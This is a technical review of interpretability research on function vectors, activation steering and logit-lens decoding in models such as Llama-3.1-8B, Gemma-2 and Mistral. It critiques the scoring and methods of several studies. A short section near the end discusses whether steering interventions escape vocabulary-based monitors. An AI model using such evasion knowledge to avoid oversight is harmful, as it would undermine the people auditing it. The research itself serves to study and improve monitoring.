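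The layer is a more promising explanation. Some of the heads in Todd's sum are as late as layer 24 of 28, where outputs are more likely to line up with the unembedding. In base Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, Nadaf's vectors steered best at layer 6.5 on average for capitals and layer 11 for antonyms. Nadaf tried to correct for the layer with a simplified tuned lens, but the average share of correct answers only rose from 0.018 to 0.023. However, this lens can only rescale and shift each entry separately, so it would miss any change that mixes entries, such as a rotation. It was also fitted to whole states, and the same correction may not suit a difference between two of them.

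Subtraction may matter even more. Todd's and Hendel's vectors keep the output class because neither method subtracts anything. Nadaf subtracts the average state on zero-shot prompts, which already state the task, as in "The capital of France is". The state at the end of such a prompt probably contains much of the information about the output class that a reader would look for in the projection, and the subtraction removes it. The resulting vector contains only what five worked examples add to an explicit instruction. That may be enough to make the model answer correctly, even if nothing in the projection looks like a capital.

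Early layers and this choice of baseline together seem the most likely explanation, with the strict scoring rule making the contrast look larger. One could easily check this by projecting the average state with examples, the average zero-shot state and their difference in the same model and layer. If city names appear among the top tokens for both averages but not for the difference, the subtraction removed them.

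### Heads whose outputs name the task

Newer Llama models do produce readable task names, but in the outputs of individual attention heads. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, found them while studying why a model's accuracy depends so much on the wording of a prompt. (This is a different group from the one that trained task vectors directly.) They studied 17 simple tasks in 13 models, mainly Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and applied the logit lens to the output of each head at the last token. Some heads gave words for the task:

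| Prompt | Head | Among the top tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The capital city of Japan is | Layer 16, head 25 | cities, towns |
| England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan: | Layer 16, head 25 | cities, towns |
| The antonym of push is | Layer 13, head 22 | opposite, reverse |
| narrow: wide; avoid: confront; revoke: grant; push: | Layer 13, head 22 | reverse, opposite |

When the prompt contains an instruction, a head might be copying "city" from it. The prompts with examples rule this out, because they contain only countries and capitals, or only pairs of opposites.

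Yang and colleagues call these lexical task heads. To find them, they wrote a list of descriptive words for each task, such as "reverse", "opposing" and "opposite" for antonyms. A head qualifies if, for at least 10% of the prompts in one style (instructions or examples), at least one of its top ten tokens is on the list. This rule is lenient, and stricter versions find fewer heads. The choice of words is somewhat subjective, but lists written by three language models led to similar sets of heads. On average, 73% of a task's lexical heads appeared with both styles of prompt. A head can express different meanings in different tasks. For example, the head that gives "cities" for capitals gives "companies" when the task is to name a product's maker.

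To test whether these heads affect behaviour, Yang and colleagues used bare queries such as "Japan:", which the model had answered wrongly. They replaced each lexical head's output with its average output on prompts that specify the task, multiplied by a chosen factor. This recovered between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task. Averages from instructions and from examples worked about equally well. Averages from a related task, such as naming the currency, didn't work, although the two tasks share some heads.

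In this form of steering, the components that steer the model can be read through the unembedding. Yang and colleagues selected the heads for this readability, but selecting them this way did not guarantee that they would influence the answer. At the 10% end of the range they have little influence, so on some tasks the answer must depend mostly on other parts of the model.

The answer comes from heads other than the lexical heads. Yang and colleagues call these retrieval heads, and their outputs decode to the answer, such as "Tokyo". When the researchers amplified the lexical heads, more retrieval heads gave the right answer, and the retrieval heads added more to that answer's logit. The lexical heads were also more active on prompts that the model answered correctly. On 14 of the 17 tasks, the number of lexical heads or the strength of their output rose with accuracy as the prompt gained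 more examples.

Ambiguous examples have the opposite effect. Given "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the model answered "America" instead of the manufacturer, "Dodge". The second example is ambiguous because North Korea is both the maker of the Hwasong-6 missile and the country it comes from. With examples like this one, the heads for "company" were less active and the heads for "country" were more active than with unambiguous examples.

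In a test on programming problems, Yang and colleagues amplified the heads that decode to "Python" while the model was completing JavaScript code. At a moderate strength, the model switched languages 90% of the time. In their worked example, a factor of 1 changed nothing, a factor of 6 made the model write Python, and a factor of 10 made it repeat the word "Python". The heads' outputs can therefore act as an instruction to later layers at a moderate strength, but make the model write the literal word when amplified too much.

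Yang and colleagues also compared the lexical heads with the 20 heads that Todd's method selects in the same model, and described the two sets as largely disjoint. The model has 1,024 heads, so even 50 lexical heads would share only about one with a random set of 20. The comparison shows that the two methods don't tend to select the same heads, which isn't very surprising, since other methods of choosing heads for function vectors also give different results from each other. It doesn't show that the model has two separate systems for representing tasks.

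A function vector built from Todd's heads may seldom project to the name of its task because most of the heads that produce the name are not in the sum. A whole state like Hendel's includes the output of every head up to that layer, so it can contain "capital" as well as "Paris". Largely the same heads produce the same words for instructions and for examples, so subtracting a prompt that states the task would cancel much of their output, as may have happened in Nadaf's vectors. But the heads that name the task can't be entirely separate from Todd's heads in every model, since Todd's antonym vector projects to "negate".

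## Whether the answer can be read from the model's states when steering works

The states in a steered run might show the answer to a particular query, although the projection of the function vector cannot. If a vector makes a model name the capital of Japan, the model has to form "Tokyo" somewhere between the layer where the vector is added and the output, and the logit lens might show it before the last layer.

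Nadaf looked for such answers in 72 combinations of task and model in a 2026 ICML paper. The paper's main conclusion is that vectors often steer a model to answers that the lens doesn't show at any layer. Several of its numbers are hard to reconcile with this, most likely because the steering scores and the lens scores come from different runs, and sometimes from different tokens.

### Twelve tasks in eight wordings

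The six models are the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. Each of the 12 tasks has 60 to 95 input-answer pairs and eight wordings, all of which name the task. For capitals, the wordings include "The capital of France is", "capital(France) =" and "What is the capital of France?".

For each wording and layer, Nadaf extracts a vector, the difference between two average states. The first version of the paper describes subtracting the average state on prompts with 15 incorrect examples, while a later version describes subtracting the zero-shot average. Nadaf then adds the vector to zero-shot prompts at different layers, with strengths from 0.5 to 5, and keeps the best accuracy for each wording. The model generates up to five tokens on most tasks, and an answer counts as correct if the right word appears anywhere in them.

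The lens scores come from zero-shot runs without the vector. Here Nadaf checks whether the first token of the right answer is among the lens's top ten, and reports the layer where this happens most often. These are the results for the base version of Llama:

| Task | No vector | Five examples | Vector, average wording | Vector, best wording | Lens top ten, no vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural | 45% | 88% | 85% | 100% | 70.0% |
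| Past tense | 50% | 96% | 89% | 100% | 67.8% |
| English to Spanish | 56% | 86% | 83% | 94% | 42.0% |
| Antonym | 46% | 76% | 74% | 92% | 62.1% |
| Country to capital | 8% | 84% | 67% | 88% | 5.6% |
| Capital letters | 7% | 86% | 41% | 90% | 11.9% |
| Synonym | 20% | 58% | 36% | 60% | 19.3% |
| Colour of an object | 3% | 49% | 36% | 48% | 2.4% |
| First letter | 17% | 26% | 36% | 46% | 0.0% |
| Category of a thing | 4% | 9% | 9% | 40% | 2.3% |
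| Opposite sentiment | 4% | 5% | 7% | 14% | (100%) |
| Reversed word | 0% | 7% | 3% | 12% | 11.3% |

The last column for sentiment is in brackets because it uses a different measure. A rewritten sentence can start with almost any word, so Nadaf checks only whether the state leans towards the correct one of two polarities.

Steering worked on most tasks in most models. The plural vector averaged between 85% and 100% in each of the six models, and the past-tense vector between 82% and 98%. Results on other tasks varied widely by model. The vector for naming a thing's category reached 90% in base Gemma but 9% in base Llama, and the vector for capital letters did almost nothing in Mistral. Over the six models, capital letters averaged 47% and first letters 63%, although Nadaf had predicted before the experiments that both would be nearly impossible to steer.

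### Where steering and reading come apart

To compare steering with reading, Nadaf sets a threshold of 10% for each. A vector steers if its accuracy is above 10%, and a task is decodable if the lens has the right token in its top ten more than 10% of the time at some layer. The 72 combinations then fall into four groups:

| | Vector steers | Vector does not steer |
|---|---|---|
| Lens shows the answer | 58 | 3 |
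| Lens does not show the answer | 10 | 1 |

Nadaf had expected most of the disagreements to be in the top right, where the model represents the answer but a vector can't bring it out. Instead, there were ten in the bottom left, where the vector works but the lens doesn't find the answer. In base Llama, the gap is widest for capitals. The vector reaches 88% with the wording "country_capital: France →" when added at layer 4, while the lens never gets above 5.6% (5 of the 90 countries).

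In most combinations, though, steering and reading both work. The evidence for a separation comes from ten of the 72 combinations, and some of these are close to the threshold. For synonyms in the instruction-tuned Mistral, the lens had the right token for 8 of 88 words (9.1%), and one more would have put the combination among those where both work.

The counts also depend on the steering score. Nadaf defines success by the average over the eight wordings, but the table's counts match the best wording. Applying the stated rule to the paper's accuracies, with the lens scores unchanged, gives 53 combinations where both work, 9 that are only steerable, 8 that are only decodable and 2 that are neither. Three of the decodable-only combinations are sentiment tasks, where guessing would score about 50% on the polarity measure, so the 10% threshold is almost meaningless. Even without those three,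 five remain, so the decodable-only group is no longer nearly empty.

A stronger form of the claim also fails. Nadaf writes that steering accuracy matches or exceeds lens accuracy for every task on every model. The detailed results contradict this for sentiment in all six models, and for three other tasks in both versions of Mistral: Spanish translation, capital letters and reversed words. In base Mistral, for example, the lens had the first token of the Spanish word in its top ten every time, while the best steering accuracy was 92%. (The two scores aren't measured on the same scale anyway, because the lens gets ten guesses.)

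### Other ways of reading the states

The lens may fail to show the answer only because the model stores it along a direction that the unembedding doesn't read. Nadaf therefore tried two trained decoders on the same unsteered states.

The first was the simplified tuned lens, which rescales and shifts each entry of the state separately. It closed only 1 of 14 gaps, for first letters in the instruction-tuned Llama, where the score rose from 4.7% to 12.8%. The earlier count was 10 gaps, and the extra four are probably sentiment tasks that count as unreadable when first tokens replace the polarity measure, because this would also explain how the other groups change.

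This test could easily have missed the answers. Suppose a state has two entries, the unembedding reads only the first, and the answer is in the second. Multiplying and shifting the first entry will never bring the answer into it. Failure under a decoder restricted in this way is therefore weaker evidence than failure under one that can rotate the state, because a less capable decoder can miss more of what is there. Nadaf argues the opposite. The capitals result is even less informative, because the best reading, which stays at 5.6%, comes from layer 32, the last layer, where the lens needs no correction.

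Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, trained full tuned lenses on 100 million tokens of ordinary text. In layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, this raised the share of geography questions for which the right answer ranked first from 26% to 70%. Nadaf trained a lens on about 8,000 states per layer, and it slightly lowered the average reading in five of the six models.

The second decoder was a probe with one hidden layer of 1,024 units, which can pick up nonlinear patterns. Nadaf trained it on 80% of each task's inputs and tested it on the rest, next to a control probe with randomly reassigned answers. A gap counted as closed if the probe had the right token in its top ten at least 10% of the time and beat the control by at least five points. By this rule it closed five of the ten gaps, which are in bold:

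| Model | Task | Correct, no vector | Correct, best vector | Lens | Probe | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base | **Capital** | 8% | 88% | 5.6% | 39.6% | 12.5% |
| Llama base | **Category** | 4% | 40% | 2.3% | 44.1% | 18.4% |
| Llama base | Colour | 3% | 48% | 2.4% | 82.4% | 88.2% |
| Llama base | First letter | 17% | 46% | 0.0% | 33.1% | 30.9% |
| Llama instruct | **First letter** | 27% | 96% | 4.7% | 49.3% | 30.9% |
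| Gemma instruct | **First letter** | 41% | 100% | 8.1% | 91.2% | 34.6% |
| Gemma instruct | Colour | 6% | 90% | 5.9% | 88.2% | 93.4% |
| Mistral instruct | **Capital** | 2% | 54% | 5.6% | 11.8% | 0.7% |
| Mistral instruct | Colour | 2% | 88% | 7.1% | 88.2% | 98.5% |
| Mistral instruct | Synonym | 9% | 44% | 9.1% | 4.9% | 4.2% |

Nadaf describes the other five as invisible to every decoder, but three of them are colours, which are few enough to guess. In Mistral the control scored 98.5%, so even a perfect probe would have beaten it by only 1.5 points, too little to pass the test.

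A more general problem is that the probe learns its own output weights for each token in the vocabulary instead of using the model's unembedding. If Japan is one of the test countries, "Tokyo" is not the right answer to any training example, so training only lowers its score. The probe can then hardly predict "Tokyo", however clearly the state represents it. On capitals in base Gemma, the probe scores 0% at its best layer, while the lens scores 93.3% on the same model. The probe also scores 0% on plurals and past tenses in both Gemma models, where the lens scores between 67% and 90%.

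The probe can name only answers that recur across inputs, such as letters and categories. A capital could count as recurring if it shares its first token with another capital, as San José and San Salvador do, which may explain the 39.6% score in Llama. That score comes from layer 2, and Nadaf takes it as evidence that the model's states contain the capital from the earliest layers. The probe could instead be listing the most common first tokens.

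The control may not rule out that the probe scores well by favoring common answers, because Nadaf describes the control as drawing labels evenly from the set of possible answers. Many things belong to the category "animal", for instance, so a probe that always listed common categories would do better on the real answers than on evenly drawn ones. The five closed gaps are therefore also uncertain, though the difference for first letters in Gemma, 91.2% against 34.6%, would be large for this to explain.

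### Runs in which the model was not answering

The remaining objections come from comparing the paper's own tables, and nobody has tested them with a new experiment.

The main lens readings come from a run without steering, in which base Llama gives the right capital 8% of the time and the lens has it in the top ten at most 5.6% of the time. The model is right 88% of the time in a separate run with the vector added. The low lens readings may therefore be accurate, since the model usually isn't about to name the capital without the vector.

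The same task in the other models supports this explanation.

| Model | Correct, no vector | Lens top ten, no vector | Correct with vector, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral instruct | 2% | 5.6% | 27% |
| Llama base | 8% | 5.6% | 67% |
| Mistral base | 14% | 30.0% | 24% |
| Llama instruct | 14% | 33.3% | 92% |
| Gemma instruct | 53% | 82.2% | 98% |
| Gemma base | 42% | 93.3% | 93% |

The lens reading is broadly higher in models that name the capital more often without help. It falls below the 10% threshold only in the two models that name the capital less than 10% of the time without help. By contrast, two models with the same lens reading have steering accuracies of 27% and 67%.

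Seven of the ten steerable-only combinations fit this pattern. In each, the model answers correctly at most 9% of the time without the vector. The other three all involve the first-letter task, which has a separate scoring problem.

Billa measured the effect directly in Gemma-2-2B by separating questions the model answers correctly from those it gets wrong. The lens scores here are for the top token only, at the best layer for each group of tasks.

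| Tasks | Lens, model correct | Lens, model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 95.4% | 17.2% |
| Sequences such as days of the week | 91.4% | 0.0% |
| Opposites, plurals and past tenses | 76.2% | 9.9% |
| Analogies | 62.1% | 3.0% |
| Geography | 46.6% | 0.9% |

These models and prompts differ from Nadaf's, but the results show how much a lens score can depend on whether the model answers correctly. Testing whether a steered answer is readable requires applying the lens to the model's states during the steered run.

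A prompt such as "The capital of France is" already specifies that the task is to name a capital, so the vector doesn't need to. Base Llama gets 84% of capitals right after five examples, so it can also produce most of the answers, but nothing in the prompt seems to make it give the answer straight away. The vector may therefore supply the expected format, or make the model more likely to answer with a single word. Neither would require the vector to contain the instruction "name the capital".

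### Readings after steering

Nadaf also applied the lens to the steered runs themselves, which avoids the mismatch between runs. For capitals in base Llama, across all wordings and all layers after the one where the vector was added, the lens ranked the right token in its top ten at most 7.8% of the time. For first letters in the same model, the maximum was 3.5%. Nadaf concludes that the vector changes the output without leaving a visible trace, perhaps by redirecting attention or changing which MLP units are active.

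The vector may well work by redirecting attention, but the answer must still be readable at the last layer, where the lens matches the model's own output. If the model's next token is the capital in 88% of runs, the last-layer lens must rank that token first in 88% of them. The same token then can't be in the lens's top ten in only 7.8% of those runs.

Both numbers could still be correct for several reasons. Steering counts as successful if the right answer appears anywhere in five generated tokens, while the lens test covers only the next token. If a model continues "The capital of France is" with "the city of Paris", it passes the steering test but not the lens test. The lens test may also check for a different token from the one the model produces. Most vocabularies have separate tokens for "Paris" with and without a space in front, so a test for one can miss the other. The post-steering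 readings may also use a different strength or insertion layer from the runs that reached 88%.

The first-letter task shows that the strength of the vector can't be the only explanation. Without any vector, base Llama gets 17% of the answers right, but the lens has the right token in its top ten 0.0% of the time at every layer, including the last, so the scoring must differ in some way. Nadaf uses the letter without a leading space as the target, while a model would normally produce the letter with a space after "The first letter of apple is". The steering score also accepts a matching string anywhere in the generated text, so a one-letter answer can count as correct because the letter appears inside another word.

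Mistakes about target tokens are easy to make and hard to notice. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) reports that the code for Qwen3 looked for "self" when the intended target was "myself". Billa corrected how the code handled digits in Mistral. Nadaf encodes each answer with and without a leading space and keeps whichever version gives a valid first token, but this rule doesn't determine which to use when both are valid.

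The lens can also give wrong readings at the last layer if the code normalises the state twice, which can happen when the software returns it already normalised. Billa's results show a possible sign of this error. On geography questions, the lens at the last layer of a Qwen model was right 0.2% of the time, and a trained correction raised this to 57.6%, although the last layer should have needed no correction. Billa attributes the drop to a normalisation mismatch, but in Gemma a similar drop remained after the correction.

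### Whether Mistral works differently

Some readings after steering differ greatly from those for Llama. In the instruction-tuned Mistral, the vector for colours raised the lens score from 1.2% to 91.8% with one wording. Nadaf suggests that function vectors in Mistral write the answer in a form that the unembedding can read, while those in Llama and Gemma change the computation without making the answer readable in this way.

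The capitals task doesn't fit this contrast between Mistral and Llama. In the instruction-tuned Mistral, steering raised the task's lens score by at most 7.8 points, although the vector's best accuracy was 54%. Nadaf acknowledges that Mistral's results are not uniform and treats the contrast as a tendency across tasks. But within Llama, too, the tasks where steering works best show the largest rise in lens score after steering, with a correlation of 0.84 in the base model and 0.82 in the instruction-tuned one. These correlations would be odd if vectors in Llama generally had no effect visible through the lens.

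Two further comparisons are supposed to support the contrast. The first copies the state from a run with a vector for the right wording into a run with a vector for a different wording, and measures how often this restores the right answer. On average it did so 28% and 30% of the time for the two Llama models, 22% and 18% for Mistral, and 21% and 10% for Gemma, which places Mistral between the two families it is supposed to differ from. The second correlates the length of a vector with how well it works on new wordings. Only the instruction-tuned Mistral has a positive correlation, and it is just 0.13. The correlation for base Mistral is essentially zero.

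Some of Mistral's high readings may also come from the choice of token. In base Mistral without any vector, the top ten contained the first token of the right Spanish word for all 88 words, compared with 31% to 48% of words in Llama and Gemma. Yet even after five examples, Mistral translated only 76% correctly. The tokenizer may split off the leading space as its own token. All 88 answers would then begin with the same token, and the lens would be scored as correct whenever a space was likely to come next. Printing the target tokens would be a quick way to check this.

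### Instructions or answers

Nadaf interprets a function vector as encoding an instruction, such as "compute the antonym", rather than an answer. A single vector steers the model to a different correct answer for each query, so it can't simply encode an answer. The claim that it encodes an instruction needs more evidence, and Nadaf offers three kinds: the vectors' projections are incoherent, the vectors steer equally well across styles of wording, and they work best in early layers, while the lens shows answers only in late ones.

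The projections have other possible explanations, including the subtraction. The vector steers across wordings, so it isn't tied to one sentence, but a vector for the output class or the answer format could also do this.

When both measurements exist, lens accuracy first passes 10% a median of 12 layers after the best layer for adding the vector, and up to 26 layers after it. For plurals in base Llama, the best layer for adding the vector is 8, and the lens passes 10% at layer 24. But the readings come from unsteered runs, so they reflect when the lens starts to work in general. Billa found that lens accuracy was zero through roughly the first 70% to 80% of the layers in four models, on ordinary questions with no vector involved. Any intervention in an early layer would therefore come long before the answer becomes readable. We can still conclude that the vector depends on the later layers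 for much of the computation that produces the answer. These prompts can't show whether those layers are following an instruction or producing an answer they could already produce, because the prompts themselves contain the instruction.

### When the lens predicts steering

Billa seems to find that steering works where the lens works, the opposite of what Nadaf found. Billa tested five models, from Pythia-2.8B to Llama-8B, on 24 sets of questions, each with two possible kinds of answer. In each model, sets with higher lens accuracy tended to be easier to steer, with a rank correlation between 0.86 and 0.91. Adding a vector at the middle layer often did nothing, and the best layers for steering were late ones where the answer could already be read with the lens.

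The two studies use different kinds of vectors. Billa averages the states before one answer, such as "Spanish", and subtracts the average of the states before other answers. The vector is supposed to make that answer more likely regardless of the question, so it can work by raising the word's score directly through the unembedding. The projection of Billa's vectors onto the target word predicted their effect, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.84 in three models. A function vector has to produce "Tokyo" for Japan and "Paris" for France. Raising scores directly through the unembedding can't do this unless the model already ranks the correct capital above the others for each country.

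Billa's correlation is partly due to sets of questions where lens accuracy is zero and steering usually has no effect. Among sets with lens accuracy above 10%, the correlation falls to about 0.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B but stays at 0.84 or higher in three other models. So lens accuracy is a useful guide for vectors that promote a particular answer. Billa's result gives little reason to expect the same of function vectors, and Nadaf's results don't contradict it.

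### What remains and how to test it

Nadaf's steering results still show that a difference of means can raise accuracy a great deal in newer models, including on tasks the model does poorly when the prompt only names them. The results are also consistent with vectors that act mainly through later layers, since the vectors can work at depths where the lens shows nothing. But the study doesn't establish that a model can give the right next token while that token stays out of the lens's top ten at every layer. This is impossible because the lens at the last layer reads the model's actual output.

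It is still unknown whether a steered answer becomes readable at a later layer than the same answer produced from examples, or only at the last layer. To find out, an experiment would need to take both measurements from the same runs. It would add the vector, let the model answer, and record which token begins the right answer and at which position. Then it would apply the lens at every layer to the state that produced that token. At the last layer, the lens must give the model's own ranking, so any other result means there is an error in the code or the scoring.

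The blog post *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* describes a similar check for the Jacobian lens. Replacing the Jacobian with the identity matrix gave exactly the same readings as the logit lens, as it should. This ruled out one source of error but didn't guarantee that the rest of the replication would succeed.

The position at which the state is read matters as well as the token. In *DecodeShare* (2026), testing 260 vectors during text generation predicted their usefulness better than testing them on the prompt. If a steered model answers "the city of Paris", the state to read is the one just before "Paris".

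Some answers also can't be identified from their first token. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) includes four software tools whose names all begin with "get_", so the first token doesn't distinguish them. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) avoids this problem by scoring the whole answer by the average log probability of its tokens. The lens could also be applied at each position of the answer, with the earlier tokens already in place.

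Reporting the answer's rank would be more informative than only checking whether it is in the top ten. Adler and colleagues used the Jacobian lens to decode what individual attention heads add on the capitals task in Gemma-2. For the best head, capitals that hadn't been among the examples typically ranked around 52nd out of 256,000 tokens. A top-ten test would count this as a failure, even though those capitals ranked above almost every other token.

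The experiment should also include prompts that don't name the task, and runs where the model does the task from examples. If the answer appears at the same layers with the vector as with examples, the gap between steering and reading is not specific to the vector. If it consistently appears later with the vector, or if a full tuned lens finds it much earlier than the logit lens does, that would be evidence about how the vector works. Nobody seems to have published a replication of Nadaf's study or a direct reply to it.

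### Monitoring a model through its vocabulary

Nadaf concludes that tools for translating a model's states into words can't detect this kind of intervention in widely used model families. A monitor that relies on such tools might therefore miss someone steering a model towards harmful behaviour.

A monitor that reads only early or middle layers could miss the behaviour, since those readings often don't show the answer even without an intervention. The stronger claim, that the intervention leaves no trace at any layer, depends on the post-steering readings that conflict with the steering scores. Reading the last layer gives the same information as the model's next-token probabilities. This may come too late to be very useful, and it doesn't explain why the model produced that token.

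None of this shows that vocabulary readings would detect a function vector either. They are better suited to suggesting what to investigate. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, written by an invited reviewer, predicts that the Jacobian lens will be useful but limited in practice, for example in generating hypotheses about strange behaviour during an audit. If an unexpected concept appears in a reading, an auditor can then investigate it with other methods.

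## How an added vector changes the output

A function vector added at an early layer has to pass through the rest of the model before it can change a word. Researchers have explained what happens on the way in three different ways. According to Todd and colleagues, the vector triggers a nonlinear computation in later layers. Yang and colleagues, who trained task vectors directly, find that later layers carry the vector forward almost linearly. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, describe a simpler step, in which the model adds a vector that turns one word into a related one. In their simplest forms, these accounts lead to different expectations:

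| What later layers do | Effect if added at the last layer | Projection of the vector | Could it give antonyms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run a computation that the vector triggers | Little or none | May have nothing to do with the task | Yes |
| Apply one linear map to the vector | Little, if the map turns the vector far | Unrelated words, if the map turns it far | No |
| Leave it as a word-vector offset | Full | Words related to the answers | No |

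### The fall in late layers

Todd and colleagues added function vectors at each layer in turn. The effect was strongest in the early and middle layers and dropped to almost nothing about two thirds of the way through the model. The drop was sharpest in the largest models. In Llama 2 70B, it came after layer 48 of 80.

A function vector works less well when added at a late layer. A word-vector offset that directly raises the scores of certain words should work just as well there, because every layer adds to the residual stream. Todd and colleagues conclude that the function vector instead activates middle-layer components that carry out the task.

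The drop shows that the vector's effect depends on later layers, but those layers could still be linear. Suppose a state has two numbers and the unembedding uses only the first. The later layers apply a linear map that rotates any added vector by a right angle and triples its length, so $(0,1)$ becomes $(3,0)$. Adding $(0,1)$ before these layers raises a word's score by 3, but adding it after them has no effect.

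The size of the states may also matter. Yang and colleagues point out that it varies a lot between layers, so a vector of fixed length may be large compared with one layer's state and small compared with another's. Vectors trained for late layers do have a useful effect there, so an extracted vector may simply point in the wrong direction for those layers.

### Tasks that go round in a circle

The stronger argument for the first account comes from tasks whose answers can also be queries. If adding $v$ turned the vector for "big" into the one for "small" and vice versa, adding it twice would lead back to "big", so $2v=0$ and $v$ would do nothing. Similarly, if adding $v$ turned the vector for each day of the week into the one for the next day, adding it seven times would lead back to the same day, so $7v=0$ and $v$ would again do nothing.

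A model only has to give the right word the highest score, not hit its vector exactly, but the earlier argument about the scores of "hot" and "cold" extends to longer cycles. Let $z_i(j)$ be the logit of day $j$ when the query is day $i$ and there is no added vector. As before, a vector added at the last layer raises the logit of day $j$ by a fixed amount $u_j$. To name the next day, it must at least make the next day beat the previous one for every query:

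$$z_i(i+1)+u_{i+1} > z_i(i-1)+u_{i-1}.$$

Adding up the seven inequalities cancels the $u$ terms, because each day appears once on either side:

$$\sum_i z_i(i+1) > \sum_i z_i(i-1).$$

A vector for the previous day requires exactly the opposite. So fixed shifts in the scores can't do both tasks for the same set of prompts, whatever the model would output without an added vector.

Todd and colleagues extracted one vector for naming the next item in a sequence and another for naming the previous item, using days, months, letters and numbers. They added each vector at layer 9 of GPT-J and printed the model's answers to seven queries, all of which were correct with either vector. After "Sunday", for example, the model gives "Monday" with the first vector and "Saturday" with the second. After "z", it gives "a" and "y" respectively. Without a vector, GPT-J mostly repeats the query. Strictly, the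 argument depends on correct answers for a full cycle, and the seven queries include only two days. But both vectors improved accuracy a lot over the whole test sets, in GPT-J and in all three sizes of Llama 2.

The log probabilities that Todd and colleagues published for capitals provide another way to check whether the vector shifts each logit by a fixed amount. If it did, the difference between any two tokens' gains would be the same for every query. For Syria, "Damascus" gained 4.9 and "London" 2.2, a difference of 2.7. For South Africa, "London" gained 1.3, so "Damascus" should have gained 4.0. That would have tied it for the third-largest gain, but the five tokens that gained the most are all the beginnings of South African place names. Similarly, "Pret" should have gained 5.6 for Syria, more than "Damascus" did, but it isn't in the top five for Syria.

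Some of the effect looks like a fixed shift. "London" gained 1.0 more than "Bangkok" when the query was about South Africa, and 0.9 more when it was about Syria. These are only two queries, but they suggest that the vector raises the scores of capitals in general in about the same pattern each time, and raises those of the right country's cities much more.

### How attention heads carry the vector

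Yang and colleagues looked for the components that pass their trained vectors on. An attention head transforms what it copies from a position by multiplying the state there by a value matrix $W_V$ and an output matrix $W_O$, which together form the head's OV circuit. With $c_j$ for the attention that the last position $N$ pays to position $j$, and leaving normalisation aside, the head's output at the last position is

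$$a=\sum_{j} c_j\,W_O W_V h_j .$$

Adding a vector $\theta$ to the state at the last position adds the term $c_N W_O W_V\theta$ to the attention head's output. The vector can also change the attention weights, but if these stay the same, the head's response is linear in $\theta$.

To test whether this route matters, Yang and colleagues took a vector trained for the middle layer and multiplied it by the OV circuits of all the heads it could affect. They summed the results, rescaled the sum to the length of the original vector and added it at the same layer in place of that vector. In Llama-3.1-8B, this restored much of the gain in accuracy. They also added the original vector to the final state to include the part that stays in the residual stream, but leaving this out made practically no difference. The direct route from the vector to the unembedding therefore seems to contribute little.

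The reconstruction worked in four other models but failed in Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 70B. The test is also rather indirect, because it adds the combined output of many later heads to an earlier layer, ignores each head's attention weight on the last position, and then passes the result through the same heads again. When Yang and colleagues instead added each layer's share at that layer, which is closer to what happens in the model, accuracy was lower. They attribute this to the differing sizes of the states.

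In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues removed the heads that mattered most. They scored each head after the insertion layer by multiplying the size of its output by the sensitivity of the right answer's probability to that output. Setting the top 10% of heads to zero reduced accuracy far more than removing a random 10%, with similar results in all eight models. Many of the top heads are just after the insertion layer, and some models have a second group near the end. These heads attend more to the last few positions than random heads do, so they are well placed to pick up the vector. But the score measures influence on the answer, and some of these heads may be needed to produce the answer with or without the vector.

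The MLPs seem less important in this study, but the evidence is weak. Yang and colleagues estimated the MLPs' contribution by feeding them the vector alone, which recovered much less accuracy than the OV circuits did. In a real run, an MLP receives the vector together with the state, and because it is nonlinear, it can respond very differently to the combination. The MLP in the toy model of a task switch is an extreme case, since it outputs zero for every word if it receives the task vector without a country.

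### Fitting a linear map

Whichever components do the carrying, one can ask whether their combined effect is linear. Yang and colleagues tried to find a single matrix $W_\ell$ for each insertion layer such that

$$W_\ell\,\theta \approx h_L^{\text{with }\theta}-h_L^{\text{without }\theta}.$$

They had the model label film reviews as "positive" or "negative". One vector isn't enough to determine a whole matrix, so they repeatedly added random noise to the vector, at half the vector's length, and recorded each change in the final state.

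They then used the matrix to build a new vector. If $\gamma_{\text{pos}}$ and $\gamma_{\text{neg}}$ are the rows of the unembedding for the two labels, the direction that should raise their combined score the most is

$$\hat\theta\;\propto\;W_\ell^{\top}\,(\gamma_{\text{pos}}+\gamma_{\text{neg}}).$$

When $\hat\theta$ was scaled to the length of the trained vector and added at the same layer, it steered about as well as the original at most layers and in all the models. This is good evidence that the matrix captures something real about how the model responds, because a vector built from a meaningless matrix would have had no effect.

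The fit is weaker evidence that the response is proportional to the vector. In thousands of dimensions, random noise is almost perpendicular to any given direction, so every noisy vector contained nearly the same amount of $\theta$. We can therefore infer little from the fit about what half of $\theta$ or twice $\theta$ would do. A component that switches on only when $\theta$ reaches 80% of its full strength would have produced almost the same data.

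The matrix is also large for the amount of data. In Llama-3.1-8B it has 4,096 rows and columns, while the film reviews supplied at most 1,000 prompts. Yang and colleagues prove a bound on the error of the reconstructed vector, but the proof needs more noisy vectors than 1,000 prompts would supply at one each. To check the theory, they estimated how much the reconstructed vector's effect on the labels should differ from the original's at each of the 32 layers. Layers with a larger estimated difference tended to have lower accuracy, with a correlation of −0.49, so the estimate accounts for about a quarter of the variation in accuracy between layers.

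A related test used a linear map fitted from the steered states at each layer to the final states. Applying this map before the unembedding gave higher accuracy at intermediate layers than the logit lens. Such a map resembles a tuned lens made for one task.

### Rotation and stretch

Any square matrix can be written as a stretch followed by a rotation (which may include a reflection):

$$W_\ell = Q_\ell\,\Sigma_\ell .$$

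Yang and colleagues used this to test what the later layers do to a vector at different depths. They applied only the rotation $Q_\ell$ to each trained vector and measured how closely the result aligned with the unembedding rows for "positive" and "negative". The rotation brought vectors from early layers much closer to those rows. These vectors projected to unrelated tokens before the rotation, but afterwards the tokens included words related to the task.

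This is how later layers can carry a vector linearly although it is unreadable where it enters, like $(0,1)$ in the two-number example.

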